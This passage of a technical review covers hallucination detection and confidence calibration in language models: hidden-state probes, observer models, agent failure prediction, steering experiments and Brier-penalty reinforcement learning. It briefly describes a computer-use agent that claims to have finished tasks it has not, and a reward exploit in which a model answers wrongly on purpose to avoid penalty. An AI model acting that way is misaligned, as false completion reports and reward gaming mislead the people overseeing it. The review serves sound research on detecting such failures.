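They classify four of the datasets as teacher-forced and say that the prompts in these datasets contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer. If a prompt about sotorasib contains G12C and G12D, with one marked as correct, a probe can read the label from the hidden states without detecting the model's uncertainty. This is a more serious problem than using prewritten answers alone, which already made probes look much better in the experiments by Cho and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues.

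Hussain and Kantarcioglu checked for such clues by measuring how similar the wrong answer's wording was to the correct answer's. This control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. It needs the correct answer, so it can be used to test a benchmark but not as a detector. Its formula also gives each pair of answers a single score, so it's unclear how the control tells the wrong answer from the correct one.

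DRIFT, a probe the paper introduces, provides more direct evidence. It learns from the changes in hidden states between four layers. On HaluEval, its AUROC was 0.96 with the prewritten answers and 0.62 with answers the model generated.

The paper says that teacher forcing inflates AUROC by up to 0.43, but its tables show no difference that large between prewritten and generated answers. The closest figure is a rise of 0.431 on the medical questions, which came from combining four detectors, not from teacher forcing. The 0.34 is therefore the better estimate, though it covers only one probe and one dataset.

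Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that two detectors survive their controls, DRIFT and SAPLMA (a version of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe). On HaluBench, one of the two datasets they classify as freely generated, both detectors scored about 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 over the 12 models. With the same 70B model, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54 and P(True) 0.60.

Unlike the probes, those two output-based scores weren't trained on labelled examples, so the comparison favours the probes. A classifier trained on token probabilities scored 0.76, which cuts the probes' lead from more than 0.30 to about 0.15. The wording control scored 0.77 on HaluBench but, according to the paper, near chance on freely generated data, so HaluBench may contain textual clues too. The study never adds hidden states to a combined output baseline, so we don't know how much of the remaining lead is a gain over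 all the output signals together.

The other dataset, RAGTruth, contains responses that models wrote from supplied passages. Human annotators marked the claims that the passages didn't support. The paper reports that every detector had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57, close to chance, but its table also includes values of 0.39 and 0.78. The researchers used 500 responses and held out a fifth for testing. With about 100 test responses, sampling error alone can move an AUROC by roughly 0.12 in either direction, so these results can't rule out a modest signal.

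### A different model as the reader

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, got much better results on the full version of RAGTruth. They used an observer, a separate model that reads the passages, the question and the finished response but writes nothing. The method works as follows:

1. The observer processes the text once, and a program saves its hidden states at a middle layer.
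2. The program averages the hidden states over the tokens of the response.
3. A standard statistical method reduces this average to 512 numbers, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its training data.
4. A logistic regression estimates the probability that the response contains an unsupported claim.

The probe was trained on 15,090 annotated responses. On 2,700 others, its AUROC ranged from 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer to 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) had already used an observer this way on news summaries, although Rathmayr and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that did so.

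The observer has no access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the response, so any sign of an unsupported claim must be in the text. The probe makes that sign easier to use. By the definitions in the theory section, this is a signal in the output, even though the detector reads the observer's hidden states. The method also works for closed models: with the 14B observer, the probe scored 0.811 on responses from GPT-4 and 0.824 on those from GPT-3.5.

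PARALLAX's near-chance results on the same dataset have several possible explanations. Its probes were trained on only about 400 responses, and DRIFT used more than 49,000 numbers from each one, so it could easily memorize them. RAGTruth's annotations describe responses from six models released by 2023, and Llama 3.3 70B isn't one of them. So either PARALLAX used responses written by other models, or its labels didn't describe the responses it used. In both cases, the scores don't show whether a model's hidden states reveal its own unsupported claims.

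Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the observer, four models | 0.418–0.728 |
| LettuceDetect-large, a text classifier trained on RAGTruth | 0.864 |
| Observer probe, four models | 0.879–0.894 |
| Average of LettuceDetect-large and the best probe | 0.924 |

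For every observer, the probe beat the direct question by at least 0.166. This doesn't mean an observer can't report what its hidden states contain. The researchers tried only one prompt and didn't tune it, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.418 suggests the prompt worked badly for that model. The probe also had thousands of labelled examples, while the direct question had none.

LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same annotations as the probes. The best probe beat it by only 0.030, but averaging their scores beat LettuceDetect by 0.060. Both detectors processed the same text, so each evidently detected signs that the other missed.

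Pooling responses from different models raises all these figures. The share of responses with unsupported claims ranged from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B, so a detector does better just by giving Mistral's responses higher scores. When computed separately for each model's responses, the best probe's AUROC averaged 0.857.

The observer results suggest a stricter test of what hidden states add, which would add an observer probe to the output baseline before adding the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Li, Ma and Wang's baseline has no reader as capable as the observer, so an observer might recover part of the gain they attribute to hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues' study can't settle this either, because they didn't probe the original models' hidden states under the same conditions.

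An observer also needs something to check the answer against. Without a source passage, it has to rely on its own knowledge, as the Qwen3 32B probe did with other models' trivia answers.

### Agents and levels of access

An agent's output is a series of actions, such as looking up a booking and then changing it, so a detector has to combine evidence from many steps. Lin and colleagues sort the main methods by the access they need and their cost:

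| Access | Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Asking the agent for its confidence | One run |
| Text | Comparing repeated runs | One run per sample |
| Token probabilities | Measuring the probability or entropy of actions | One run |
| Hidden states | Probing | About one run |

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared these methods, except for probing, on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. Each agent did every task once at temperature zero and three more times at temperature 0.7. Comparing the runs was often the best way to predict whether the temperature-zero run had succeeded. Two versions of this usually did best. One had another model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome, and the other compared the kinds of action the runs used. Among the methods that need little extra computation, asking the agent to assess its own run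 was the best in most settings.

The results for token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across steps. On telecom tasks with Qwen3.5 9B, the AUROC was 0.23 using the probability of the first action and 0.73 using the average over all actions. The study's estimates typically have a margin of error of about 0.10 in either direction, so small differences between methods mean little.

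More access to a model doesn't guarantee better detection. *CURA* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer and sometimes claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. The best token-probability score detected these false claims with an AUROC of 0.687, and several scores based only on the agent's behaviour did better.

A second model's token probabilities can also help judge a closed agent's actions. In *Proxy Confidence* (2026), this method gave an AUROC of 0.894 on AppWorld, compared with 0.788 for the agent's own report.

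None of these comparisons measures what an agent's hidden states would add. Lin and colleagues also found no study that tests whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict errors in an agent's actions. Any such study should include the step number in its output baseline. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that successful and failed attempts differ in length, so a score based only on the step number can match or beat a real confidence signal when all steps are pooled.

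### Checking a claim about hidden states

These questions help in judging a claim that hidden states contain a sign of error that is missing from the output:

1. Does the baseline include the prompt, the full response, repeated samples, token probabilities and the model's answers to follow-up questions?
2. Did the output-based detector learn from the same labelled examples as the probe?
3. Did the model under test write the answers itself, and do the labels describe those exact answers?
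4. Are the test questions new to both detectors, and are the answers new as well?
5. Does the study report the AUROC with and without hidden states, and does it do so separately for repeated errors?
6. Would an observer that read only the text do just as well?

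## Causal experiments: what the hidden-state signal represents

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting whether an answer is true, or whether the model recalled it rather than guessed. The two usually coincide, because recalled answers are right more often than guesses, but they differ when the model recalls something false. To find out which one the probe detects, researchers interfere with the network while it computes an answer and see what changes.

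### Recalled errors and guesses

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Barack Obama. Training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together, and a model that has learned this association can correctly complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" with "Chicago". The same association can lead it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", when the right answer is Honolulu. (The paper's example of a correct completion is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.) A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete the birthplace sentence about her with "Portland", which is a guess.

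The Chicago answer is an *associated error*, a wrong answer driven by a strong learned association with the subject. The Portland answer is an *unassociated error*, a wrong answer not driven by such an association.

The experiment itself used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. Cheang and colleagues sorted the answers from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as follows:

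1. The model completes a prompt such as "The name of the father of [person] is" with its most likely answer, and a program records the output probabilities, P.
2. The program runs the prompt again but blocks attention from the person's name. Attention is the part of each layer that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. This gives new output probabilities, Q.
3. The program measures how far apart P and Q are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
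4. A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

The divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p(i) ln[p(i)/m(i)] + ½ Σ q(i) ln[q(i)/m(i)],

where m(i) is the average of p(i) and q(i). Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 0.8, Honolulu 0.1 and all other cities 0.1, and blocking Obama's name changes these to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 (invented figures). The divergence is 0.31 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name only lowers Portland from 0.20 to 0.15, the divergence is about 0.002.

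| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on a strict threshold, which is how much correct answers depend on the person's name on average. An error can depend on the name as much as many correct answers do and still count as unassociated, because those answers also fall below the average.

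Associated errors are more common for famous people. In the group with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were associated. In the group with the fewest views, about one in a hundred errors was associated.

### Detecting each kind

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error. Each probe learned from 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and they tested it on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for Llama, with sample agreement from a separate test that used five answers per prompt:

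| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Sample agreement | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every detector does much worse on associated errors. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. At those rates, across all of Llama's correct answers and associated errors, it would catch about 845 errors and wrongly flag about 1,125 correct answers.

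But 0.69 is better than chance, token probability or sample agreement. The hidden states may contain some sign of associated errors that these two output-based scores miss. The advantage could also come from training the probe on labels, since it might learn from them that Llama gets fathers wrong more often than birth dates.

Training a model to refuse gave a similar result. In one version, Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse on 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers on 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82% of the time where it had made unassociated errors, but it refused about as often where it had made associated errors (28%) as where it had been right (29.5%). When they trained it to refuse on associated errors instead, it refused on only 33% of new prompts that had produced such errors.

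### What is circular in the evidence

Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those strongly affected by blocking attention from the name, so that effect follows from the definition. They acknowledge this, and as independent evidence they corrupted the hidden states at the name and, separately, at the last token. Both interventions had large effects on correct answers and associated errors, and much weaker effects on unassociated errors. But corrupting the hidden states at the name removes much the same information as blocking attention from it, so the first test is only partly independent.

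Measurements made without any intervention are more convincing. The hidden states at the name had about the same average size for correct answers and associated errors, but were about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The link with page views also uses data from outside the model.

The divergence also depends partly on how confident the model was. If blocking the name leaves the probability spread over many answers, the distribution changes more when the model was confident than when it was less confident. The sorting rule therefore tends to put confident errors in the associated group. That alone would make token probability a poor detector of errors in that group and a good one in the other. The sorting could affect the probes too, since hidden states also reflect confidence. Comparing associated and unassociated errors with the same token probability would show how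 much of the difference between the groups remains.

The experiments are good evidence that hidden states carry a strong signal of recall. The evidence that hidden states carry no signal of truth is weaker, because the experiments cover only two small models and four kinds of fact.

### Why probes do well on misconceptions

The probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.80 to 0.97. The popular myths in TruthfulQA should be typical associated errors, so these scores seem to contradict Cheang and colleagues' results.

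Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also report good results on TruthfulQA. For each of 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right one. They then averaged these differences across the questions to get a direction. Choosing the answer furthest along that direction was right 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the answer with the highest token probability. When used to judge answers individually, the method had an AUROC of only 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probability.

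One possible explanation is that both of these studies used prewritten answers, while Cheang and colleagues used the models' own. In the two small experiments described earlier, probes trained on prewritten answers did much worse on generated ones. The cause is probably how test writers phrase answers, rather than that the model didn't write them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their normal AUROC on text generated by other models.

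Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* that a probe can rely on the answer alone. They trained probes on models' own answers, then blocked attention from the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". Some of the probes' predictions flipped, while others barely changed. The predictions that didn't flip also stayed nearly the same when the model read the answer without any question. In these cases the sign of error is in the answer's text, which an output-based method could also examine. The answers in these cases tended to be less accurate and about more obscure subjects.

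The point at which a probe reads the hidden states may matter too. Cheang and colleagues' analysis focuses on the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, while the TruthfulQA probes read the end of the answer. By then the model has processed the whole claim, and its hidden states may encode that the claim is a myth. The timing probably matters less for a short answer, such as a father's name. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that probes used before the answer perform nearly as well as later detectors on short, constrained answers, but not on long questions that require several steps.

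The labels are another likely reason. A probe trained on TruthfulQA learns from labels that identify popular claims as false, and the model may have been trained on many articles debunking those claims. Its hidden states could then encode that a claim is a known myth, and the probe could learn to use that signal. A wrong name for someone's father would have no similar signal. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for TruthfulQA, science questions and school biology were nearly at right angles in two of the three models they compared. A general signal of truth should point in much the same direction on all three.

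The mix of errors can explain high scores on ordinary trivia, but not on misconceptions. If 16% of errors are associated, and the last-token AUROC is 0.69 for those and 0.93 for the rest, the weighted average is 0.89, well above the result for associated errors. A test made up of myths should contain a larger share of associated errors and so have a lower average. A fairer comparison would train probes on models' own answers to questions about misconceptions, and report associated and unassociated errors separately.

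### Steering towards the right answer

If a probe's direction represents truth and the model uses it to choose answers, pushing the hidden states along that direction should correct some errors. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 trivia questions on seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters.

Their probes were modest detectors, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73. The average probability of the answer's tokens did better in five of the seven models. For Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 0.752, compared with 0.671 for the probe. The paper's abstract lists the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia 6.9B, but its results table gives 0.101.

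Roy and colleagues argue that the advantage of probes is timing. In three models, the signal was strongest before the first word of the answer. For Pythia 1.4B, the AUROC fell from 0.663 at that point to 0.580 four tokens later. Two of the three declines were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests. They report that one remains significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for all seven models, but that correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and the smallest was 0.012. Output-based methods also aren't necessarily later. The network computes the first token's probabilities in the same pass as the hidden state, so anyone with access to those probabilities could measure their entropy before the model writes anything.

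To steer the models, the researchers took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. They added this difference at one layer, just before the answer began, using three strengths in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

A result of exactly zero corrections is suspicious, even though it looks like strong evidence. If they steered every wrong answer, they made more than 14,000 attempts, and even random changes should occasionally have produced a right answer. Sampling at temperature 0.7 should also have corrected some errors without any steering, yet they report zero corrections there too. They didn't compare against a random direction or report how many answers changed, so the intervention may have had almost no effect, damaged the text, or contained a fault.

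Other studies do find effects. Cho and colleagues, whose steering was described earlier, reduced errors on TruthfulQA by about four points. They steered at every token rather than at just one, and their word-overlap grading is more lenient than the exact match Roy and colleagues required. In *HACK*, steering corrected a larger share of errors on questions whose answers the model had learned than on questions whose answers it hadn't.

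That difference suggests why steering often fails. Steering adds the same vector for every question, so it can't supply the name of a particular person's father. At most, it can change how likely the model is to give each answer it already has available, and this may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering improved some answers to reasoning problems and worsened others, with no consistent gain. Steering at more positions changed more answers but mainly increased the number that got worse. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing the direction, and none consistently helped, though its tests were small.

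The best direction for detecting something may also be poor for changing it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that separated fake from real cases perfectly, while the direction that made the model refuse separated them with an AUROC of only about 0.7. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also found that the best direction for probing was almost never the best for steering. In a test across layers, the two matched in only one of 60 combinations. The best steering direction was usually closer to the difference between the averages. Roy and colleagues already used such a difference, so their choice of direction probably doesn't explain their result.

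Steering may be more useful for making a model abstain. In the same comparison of probing and steering, pushing hidden states towards "unknown" turned uncertain errors into abstentions much more readily than it did confident errors. The refusal training also worked best on errors that the model hadn't recalled from a strong association.

### Matching detectors to causes

An associated error can arise in two ways. The model may have learned that Obama was born in Chicago. Or it may have learned that he was born in Honolulu but answered "Chicago" because it associates him more strongly with that city. The second kind should be easier to detect, because the model still encodes the right answer.

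*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a competition between "keys", learned associations that each lead to a different answer. In the paper's example, the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records, as both did, and was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model still chooses Clapton, possibly because it associates the record label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

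In their model, the odds of the right answer over the wrong one are proportional to

[π(right key) / π(wrong key)] × [P(question | right key) / P(question | wrong key)].

Here π is the overall strength of an association from training, and the second ratio compares how closely the question's wording is tied to each key. If Clapton's key is twice as strong overall and 1.5 times as closely tied to the wording, the odds are three to one for Clapton.

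Tong and colleagues tested the first part by continuing the training of three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. When they showed one fact more often than its rival, the models' preference shifted towards it. Between the lowest and highest settings, their measure of preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2. Because they controlled the training data, this is direct evidence that frequency affects which answer a model prefers, though the size of the effect varied greatly between models.

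Their detector looks for a suppressed right answer. It blanks out each keyword in the question and measures how much the model's preference changes between its answer and an alternative. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the process. Removing "Warner Bros. Records" may let the clue about the All-Stars determine the answer, so the model switches to Stewart. If the model had already chosen Stewart, removing the All-Stars clue would tend to leave it without a clear preference. A classifier learns from labelled examples which pattern of changes goes with errors. The method needs access to the model's input vectors to blank out a keyword, but it measures the model's output under different prompts.

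The paper distinguishes four causes of error and suggests detectors for each. The last three columns give each cause's share of the errors made on questions about scientists (ScientistQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Cause | Suitable detector | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Sampling or hidden states | 43% | 37% | 21% |
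| The model has learned something false | Outside evidence | 5% | 48% | 7% |
| A misleading association wins | Removing keywords | 35% | 11% | 47% |
| The reasoning is unstable | Sampling or hidden states | 15% | 2% | 20% |

Some detection results with Llama 3.1 8B fit this scheme. On ScientistQA questions whose facts the model knew, misleading associations caused 57% of errors. Removing keywords had an AUROC of 0.910 there, against 0.730 for the best hidden-state method, 0.593 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.518 for semantic entropy. On GSM8K, where an error may build up over several steps, hidden states (0.806) and SelfCheckGPT (0.790) did better than removing keywords (0.747).

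On TriviaQA, misleading associations caused only 11% of errors, yet the keyword-removal method scored 0.949, higher than any other method. Its classifier must have been using something besides the pattern it was designed to find. The classifier had labelled examples and an alternative answer to compare, neither of which SelfCheckGPT uses.

Tong and colleagues also assigned causes to the errors after the fact, using repeated answers and a separate test of the model's knowledge. They labelled errors unstable because the repeated answers varied, so sampling is bound to suit those errors. A developer can't use the table to choose a detector for a single new answer, because the cause of any error in it is not yet known. The table is more useful for choosing a combination of detectors for a whole application after examining some of its errors.

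### When only outside evidence helps

In the third case in the theory section, the model learned from its training data that sotorasib targets G12D, so neither its outputs nor its hidden states contain a sign of doubt. Removing keywords doesn't help with this error either, because the model never learned G12C and so has no suppressed answer to reveal.

Checking answers against an outside source can still expose the mistake. Tong and colleagues tested MiniCheck, a program that compares claims with reference text. Given full profiles of the scientists and both possible answers to compare, it reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the full ScientistQA set. That is close to a best case, because the profiles cover the same facts as the questions. On GSM8K, the same method scored 0.506.

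Deciding when to look something up is harder. Many systems could save money by checking only answers with low confidence scores, but they would miss associated errors. Finding them requires checking some confident answers too, especially about well-known subjects, where Cheang and colleagues found that these errors are most common.

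## Training experiments: bringing stated confidence closer to the internal signal

A model's hidden states often contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. When Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia, a probe of the last layer had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence. Training might close this gap. Anyone who can read the model's text could then use this information, and fewer confident answers would need checking.

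### Why the stated number departs from the internal signal

One explanation is that the network computes its stated confidence and the internal signal separately. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They trained one probe to predict this accuracy from the model's hidden states, and another to predict the percentage the model stated when asked only for its confidence.

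Both probes worked, but their weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5 7B. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but doesn't use it when it states a number.

The right angle alone is weak evidence for this. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, and probes for two weakly related quantities will usually be nearly at right angles too. A better test removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The probe for stated confidence still kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, so the stated number seems to depend little on the accuracy signal.

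Miao and Ungar also report that asking for an answer and a confidence together makes the two signals point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.63. They attribute this to interference from the model's reasoning. But their prompt asks for the confidence first, and they recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The prompt's instructions are a more likely cause.

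Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. They used two models with about 3 billion parameters:

1. The model answers a question, then rates its confidence from 0 to 99.
2. The researchers replace its wrong answer with the right one and ask for the rating again.
3. They select the cases in which this replacement sharply lowers the model's preference for high numbers.
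4. They trace which connections between the network's components carry the difference.

About 3,000 connections, out of more than 500,000, carried most of it. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

A control experiment suggests that these connections respond to the model's own answer, even when it is wrong. In one case, Qwen2.5 3B had answered that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. Across the selected cases, replacing the model's answer with the right one lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.5 points on the researchers' scale. A plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7 points, and an unrelated one, such as "board game", lowered it by 8.7. The model was evidently confident in whatever it had answered, which fits Kumaran's proposal that stated confidence reflects commitment.

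Zhao and colleagues selected these cases because the right answer lowered confidence, so we can't conclude from them that stated confidence always ignores correctness. In other cases the right answer raised confidence, and none of the ten most important components were the same.

The number isn't arbitrary, however. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), replacing the hidden states just after Gemma's answer with average values disrupted its confidence report. According to Miao and Ungar, the paper shows that the model stores a confidence signal beside the answer and retrieves it later. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes stated confidence as a yes-or-no filter for whether the output looks plausible.

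### Correcting the number without training

Both groups also changed stated confidence by steering. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then steered the model until its average stated confidence was close to that target. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The paper calls this a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures give a range of 3.4 to 10.6. A developer with access to the hidden states could display the probe's estimate directly, without steering the model.

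Zhao and colleagues instead subtracted the same vector for every question. With Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, this cut the calibration error from 0.570 to 0.020. The average squared error was 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time would get about the same score by stating 20% for every answer. A standard formula that rescales the stated numbers without changing their order reduced the calibration error further, to 0.008. Neither paper reports AUROC for its steered confidence, so the improvements don't show that the new numbers separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

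### Penalties that favour accurate confidence

A developer training a model to state its confidence needs a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the stated confidence is accurate. The distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) doesn't meet this requirement. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30, so this penalty would teach the model to exaggerate.

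Squaring the distance solves the problem. If q is the stated confidence and p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. In the same example, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, and stating 95% gives 0.27. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

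The chance p depends on what the model can distinguish. If the model has no information it can use to tell the wrong answer, G12D, from nine right ones, the best confidence to state for all ten is the group's base rate, 90%, as with the 1,000 unanimous answers in the theory section. Stating 10% for all ten would be better for G12D but would raise the average penalty from 0.09 to 0.73. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore state 90% for G12D.

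Wang and colleagues prove a version of this limit in which p is the model's chance of being right, given the internal state from which it generates its confidence. Whatever confidence the model states, its expected penalty is at least p(1 − p).

Developers can use the penalty in ordinary supervised training. *ConfTuner* (2025) penalizes the probabilities a model gives to different confidence values, based on whether its answer was right. Reinforcement learning, which samples responses and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, can train the answers along with the stated confidence.

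### Reinforcement learning with a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B with the reward

R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With the best choice of q, the expected reward is p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the model has no reason to choose the less likely answer.

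The first term matters because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could deliberately answer wrongly, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Some other proper scoring rules allow this exploit even with the first term. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average when the model states 50%, which is worse than the zero for a deliberate error.

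The main experiment used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with ten paragraphs of text. Answering required two of the paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both of them from two-thirds of the examples. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The researchers then tested it on six other question sets. In this table, ECE is the expected calibration error, and the classifier is a second language model trained to judge the first one's answers:

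| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

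Adding the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly and made stated confidence much more useful. The confidence ranking carried over to new tasks almost unchanged, so the model learned more than which HotpotQA questions it gets wrong. Calibration carried over less well, and the trained model could still give high confidence to two contradictory answers.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the model trained with that reward to leave out its uncertainty analysis raised its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for right answers to write such an analysis lowered its error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

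It's less clear whether the training revealed anything hidden. A missing paragraph is visible in the prompt, so the model may have learned to lower its confidence when it couldn't find the evidence. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained only for right answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 for the new stated confidence. The output therefore already contained a sign of error, and training may have mainly taught the model to state it. A linear probe scored only 0.55, but it read the final layer, which is often not the best layer to probe.

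Results on mathematics were weaker. After the model was trained on mathematics problems, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier. Starting the training with 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

### When a model rarely states low confidence

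Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If nearly all its stated confidences are close to the top of the scale, it rarely discovers that a lower number would have earned more. Wang and colleagues show that each update changes the model's tendency to state a confidence c in proportion to

π(c) × [u(c) − ū],

where π(c) is the probability that the model states c, u(c) is the expected reward for doing so, and ū is the average reward.

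Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 98% of its attempts and 30% in the other 2%. Training's push towards 30% is then about 0.008. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues. Calibration error fell, but the model kept using only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

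In Wang and colleagues' main results, average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.719 for the untrained model to 0.824 after training, so their claim that AUROC failed to rise during training is too strong as a general conclusion. The narrow starting range seems to limit improvement without preventing it.

Their solution is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and a score for that response, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, each right response gets a target of 70% and each wrong one 20%. Across all 50 responses, the targets average 40%, the model's success rate on the question. The researchers use equal numbers of examples at each target value, and they train the model on the reasoning from right responses only,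 so it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

These are the averages for eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions:

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Mathematics: AUROC | ECE | Other questions: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Supervised round only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
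| Both | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The supervised round also helped with four other reinforcement learning methods. The model trained only on mathematics, and on other questions the round mostly improved calibration. The supervised round alone nearly halved the calibration error on those questions but made the ranking worse.

### A failed attempt to distil agreement, and its rescue

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so a developer might train a model to state, in a single response, the confidence those ten answers would justify. Researchers call this distillation. Cacioli preregistered a test of this on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and he set each question's target confidence by the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He kept only the questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid training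 the model on wrong answers.

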